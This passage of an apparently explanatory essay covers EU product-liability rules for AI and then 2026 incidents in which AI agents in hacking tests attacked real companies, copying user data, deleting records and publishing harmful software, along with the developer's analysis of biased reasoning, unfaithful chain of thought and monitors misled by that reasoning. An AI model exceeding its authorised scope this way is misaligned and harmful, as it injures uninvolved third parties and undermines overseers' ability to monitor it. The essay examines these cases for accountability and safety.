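The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The injured person doesn't need to have bought or used the product. Under Article 9, once she has shown a court that her claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them, and can require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the preamble, disclosure can include new documents that the company compiles from existing evidence, which might well cover an augmented video.

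She still has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, the causal link or both, if she shows they are likely. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

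Suppose a car sold in Germany in 2027 hits a parked van in the same way, and the manufacturer says it can't find the data. If the data turn out to be on its servers, the court could presume a defect even if the manufacturer made an honest mistake, because Article 10 doesn't require bad faith. That is milder than what Bloom refused to grant, since the manufacturer could still contest the presumption, whereas Tesla would have lost the chance to contest the point.

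If the manufacturer does produce the data, and they show that the car detected the van but didn't brake, with no reason recorded, the injured person could argue that a defect is likely and that she can't realistically prove more. The manufacturer would then have a strong motive to rerun its software and show that the driver's foot had disabled the brakes. The directive gives her no right to an explanation as such, but the manufacturer, which is best able to provide one, risks liability if it doesn't. This may be more effective than the vague duties in the AI Act.

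The driver's fault would also matter less under the directive. In Florida, McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the damage, though the manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from the driver. But the directive provides only for compensation, so there would be no punitive damages like the $200 million awarded in Florida.

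Neither system solves the problem that the Florida plaintiffs faced for 17 months. A court can penalise a company for not disclosing evidence only if someone can show that the evidence exists. The directive doesn't require anyone to preserve the wreck, and a European claimant without access to the car's computer might have to accept the manufacturer's word.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

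The Commission had planned a second law for cases that product liability does not cover. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, covered claims based on fault, so it could have applied to deployers as well as providers. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system before the injured person sued, if she had already asked the company and been refused. In some circumstances, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

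Early disclosure would have been particularly useful in cases involving AI systems, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before a lawsuit begins. Benavides's family sued Tesla almost two years after the crash. Without the second directive, someone harmed by a careless deployer, such as a water company that ignored warnings about its controller, has to rely on ordinary national law, where rules on access to evidence differ widely between member states.

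The Product Liability Directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It would not have helped CK, whose only loss was a phone contract. Companies cannot claim under it either, so if an AI system broke into a business's computers, the business would need some other law to make the provider pay.

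## AI agents that entered other companies' systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into businesses' computers. Agents are language models that work through long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Developers were testing how well these agents could hack, using fictional companies on networks that should have had no internet connection. Some of the networks were connected, and the agents attacked real companies that knew nothing about the tests.

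The fullest explanation is in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where Anthropic uses logs, written reasoning and experiments to work out why Claude acted as it did in four incidents. Anthropic, which develops and provides Claude, shared responsibility for the tests with a security firm called Irregular. The companies that Claude attacked were third parties.

### What the agents did

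In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments. Claude's instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Claude model | What it did | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
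| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository and entered a company's database | 15 outside systems that ran the software, one of them belonging to the company with the database | The repository removed the software within an hour |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | The company and the users of its app | It lost access |
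| Internal research model | Entered an outside system after its intended target shut down | An unrelated company | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after accidentally making its target unreachable | An outside party, and a person whose details it read | It used up its computing allowance |

The early Opus 4.6 had first tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.

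Other developers had similar incidents in tests involving Irregular. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. It reportedly stopped each time it identified a company as real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) and took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The model also reportedly changed that company's internal systems (Reuters, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*).

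In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

### Two explanations in six weeks

Anthropic first explained its incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, which was arguably reasonable given its instructions. On that account, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend.

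This explanation relied heavily on Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes between actions. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic should have known to be more careful from its own 2025 study of how Claude adds numbers.

For the September assessment, researchers used four kinds of evidence:

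- They read the chain of thought alongside the log of actions. Models do not always write down everything that influences them, as Anthropic's own tests and work by Betley and colleagues (2026) had found.
- They cut a log off at a chosen point, added a question and had the model answer it, as if someone had interrupted the test. The answers changed with the wording of the question.
- They edited a log, for example to add signs that a system was real, and ran the model from that point many times. An edited log can't fully reproduce the original test, and earlier bad behaviour in the log may encourage more of it.
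- They studied the model's internal activity. One tool describes this activity in a paragraph of English but can make things up. Another measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, since both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately. Editing the logs seems to give better evidence of what caused an action, because it tests a supposed cause directly, as the driving experiments did.

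The new explanation is that two faults in the models were responsible. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goal or trying to hide what it had done.

### Whether the written reasoning was faithful

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed each result it had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the log. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% of them that way.

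The researchers then restarted runs from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The model now wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as before. If its decision had depended on believing that nothing was real, doubt should have made it more cautious.

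The belief did matter somewhat, however. When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5's stated reason therefore seems partly faithful at best, since it took an explicit statement that the target was real to stop the model, even though it already had strong evidence of this.

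Opus 4.7 gave a different reason. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the business was long established barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an instruction forbidding access cut it to zero. The stated reason therefore seems to have influenced the model's behaviour, but it was a poor reason. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model answered every time that it did not have permission.

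The internal research model stopped after writing that it had recognised a real company. This reason also seems faithful, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. But even with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort in its newest model stopping by itself, but the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

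How lucky this was depends on whether the model's decisions were independent. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping during each set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If whatever made it continue once also made it continue the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The study of internal activity produced weaker evidence. In 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of these, the tool that describes internal activity indicated that the surroundings were real. Some of the tool's descriptions also suggested that the model was making excuses to continue, but they may only have been describing its text, which argued for continuing. When researchers presented a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible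 harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic still found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### How far the explanation goes

Anthropic did not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises in which the task was impossible and the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

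A company that Mythos 5 attacked might learn more from this than from the model's chain of thought, because it identifies a choice that people could have made differently.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the answers and reasoning, and could not check all of the classifications by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They also examined the Opus 4.6 incident in much less depth than the other three.

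Testing whether newer models have improved is difficult too. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that some or all of the situation was fake. This time the models were right, so the test can't show how they would behave towards a real company.

### What the testers could have seen

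Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the testers had far more time to react than a driver or an air traffic controller. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around action 30 and published the harmful software at around action 1,400. A simple alert that the test machine had reached the internet would have been enough for someone to end the run without understanding the model's reasoning.

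Nobody knew that the internet connection existed. In its July post, Anthropic acknowledged that checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The tests also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public models, because they would have blocked the exercise.

Anthropic later ran several monitoring systems on the logs. New monitors designed to catch a model leaving its test environment worked reliably. A language model that reviews logs afterwards for dangerous behaviour flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

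Removing the reasoning does not always work. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. A monitor probably needs to check the actions both with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if they look dangerous in either case.

### What the affected companies were told

The affected companies depended on the developers and Irregular to tell them what had happened. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 27 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it publicly disclosed the incidents, but it reported in September that it had notified all affected parties.

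| Incidents | When they happened | When the developer found out | When affected companies were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April 2026 or later | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | August | After the discovery in August | 9 September |
| Google's three | May 2026 | Irregular told developers in late July | During the investigation | September, after a press report |

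The organisation in the fourth incident therefore waited about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the group that included this incident. By August, the organisation might have deleted its own records of the intrusion.

The public accounts also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The September assessment adds that the model also deleted a user account and read people's chat histories. Anthropic may have told the company this privately, but neither post mentions whether anyone told the users.

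Meta has explained much less. It blamed a configuration error by Irregular, in a statement quoted from CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's disclosure brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

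The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the victims of one Anthropic incident as unidentified companies and uses the date of Anthropic's announcement as the incident date. Keeping the names private may protect the companies from further attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

### The developer as investigator

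A company that notices an intrusion can use its own records to find out what the intruder touched, but not why an AI agent chose that company or whether it would do so again. The developer has the chain of thought and the model, so it can run experiments that the victim can't. It then writes the explanation and judges how badly its own product behaved. The Florida plaintiffs knew that Tesla might have a record of their crash, whereas the organisations that Anthropic contacted first didn't know there had been an incident.

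In Anthropic's favour, its second explanation was more damaging to it than its first, and it published the Mythos 5 log so that others could check its analysis. But for six weeks the public had an explanation that made the models look better than the evidence justified, and no outsider could correct it. On 31 August, Anthropic was still describing a "failure of operational security", as TechSpot reported, though it also admitted that its models were not perfectly aligned.

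Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR can see logs from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation. No findings about the four incidents appear to be public yet.

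The independence of such reviews depends partly on who controls publication. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

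METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its main weakness is that it needs the developer's permission, whereas the NTSB could investigate Uber whether or not Uber agreed.

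AISI, a government body, ran the test and published the first report, so Anthropic did not control when the public found out. AISI also released an investigation alongside Anthropic's October assessment. But AISI had chosen to allow internet access, so it was partly investigating its own decision.

### Duties to report and the case for volunteering

Existing reporting duties mostly don't require the developer to tell the victim. Under the GDPR, a company that suffers a data breach generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, but the 72 hours start only when it becomes aware of the breach. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An intrusion that exposes personal data might count, but it is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in testing. California's law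 on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of those incidents focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover these intrusions.

Criminal law might give victims another way to get answers, but prosecutors in the United States can choose which cases to pursue. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a complaint (*Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*), which is too strong for the United States. Hacking offences also usually require intent, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular appears to have intended to attack these companies.

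The developers' best argument for voluntary disclosure is that it has worked. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, where it found intrusions that the victims it reached had not noticed. Anthropic then encouraged other developers to search their own logs. It describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice in which people report mistakes freely because the aim is to fix the system. A company that expected to be punished for what it found might search less thoroughly.

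But voluntary disclosure lets developers decide which incidents to disclose. Google said it kept its incidents private because its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Gemini did stop in all three incidents, which is better evidence than the single stop by Anthropic's research model. Still, Anthropic changed its view of that stop only after rerunning the log, and outsiders can't rerun Gemini's logs. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until journalists reported it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

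Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has supported calls for developers to agree on common standards for reporting serious incidents. Such standards could have separate rules for telling the public and telling the affected company. There may be good reasons to delay a public announcement, such as giving the company time to secure its systems. It is much harder to justify a delay in telling the company, or in giving it the part of the log that shows what the agent did to its systems. The developer could provide that part of the log within days, well before it can explain why the agent acted as it did.
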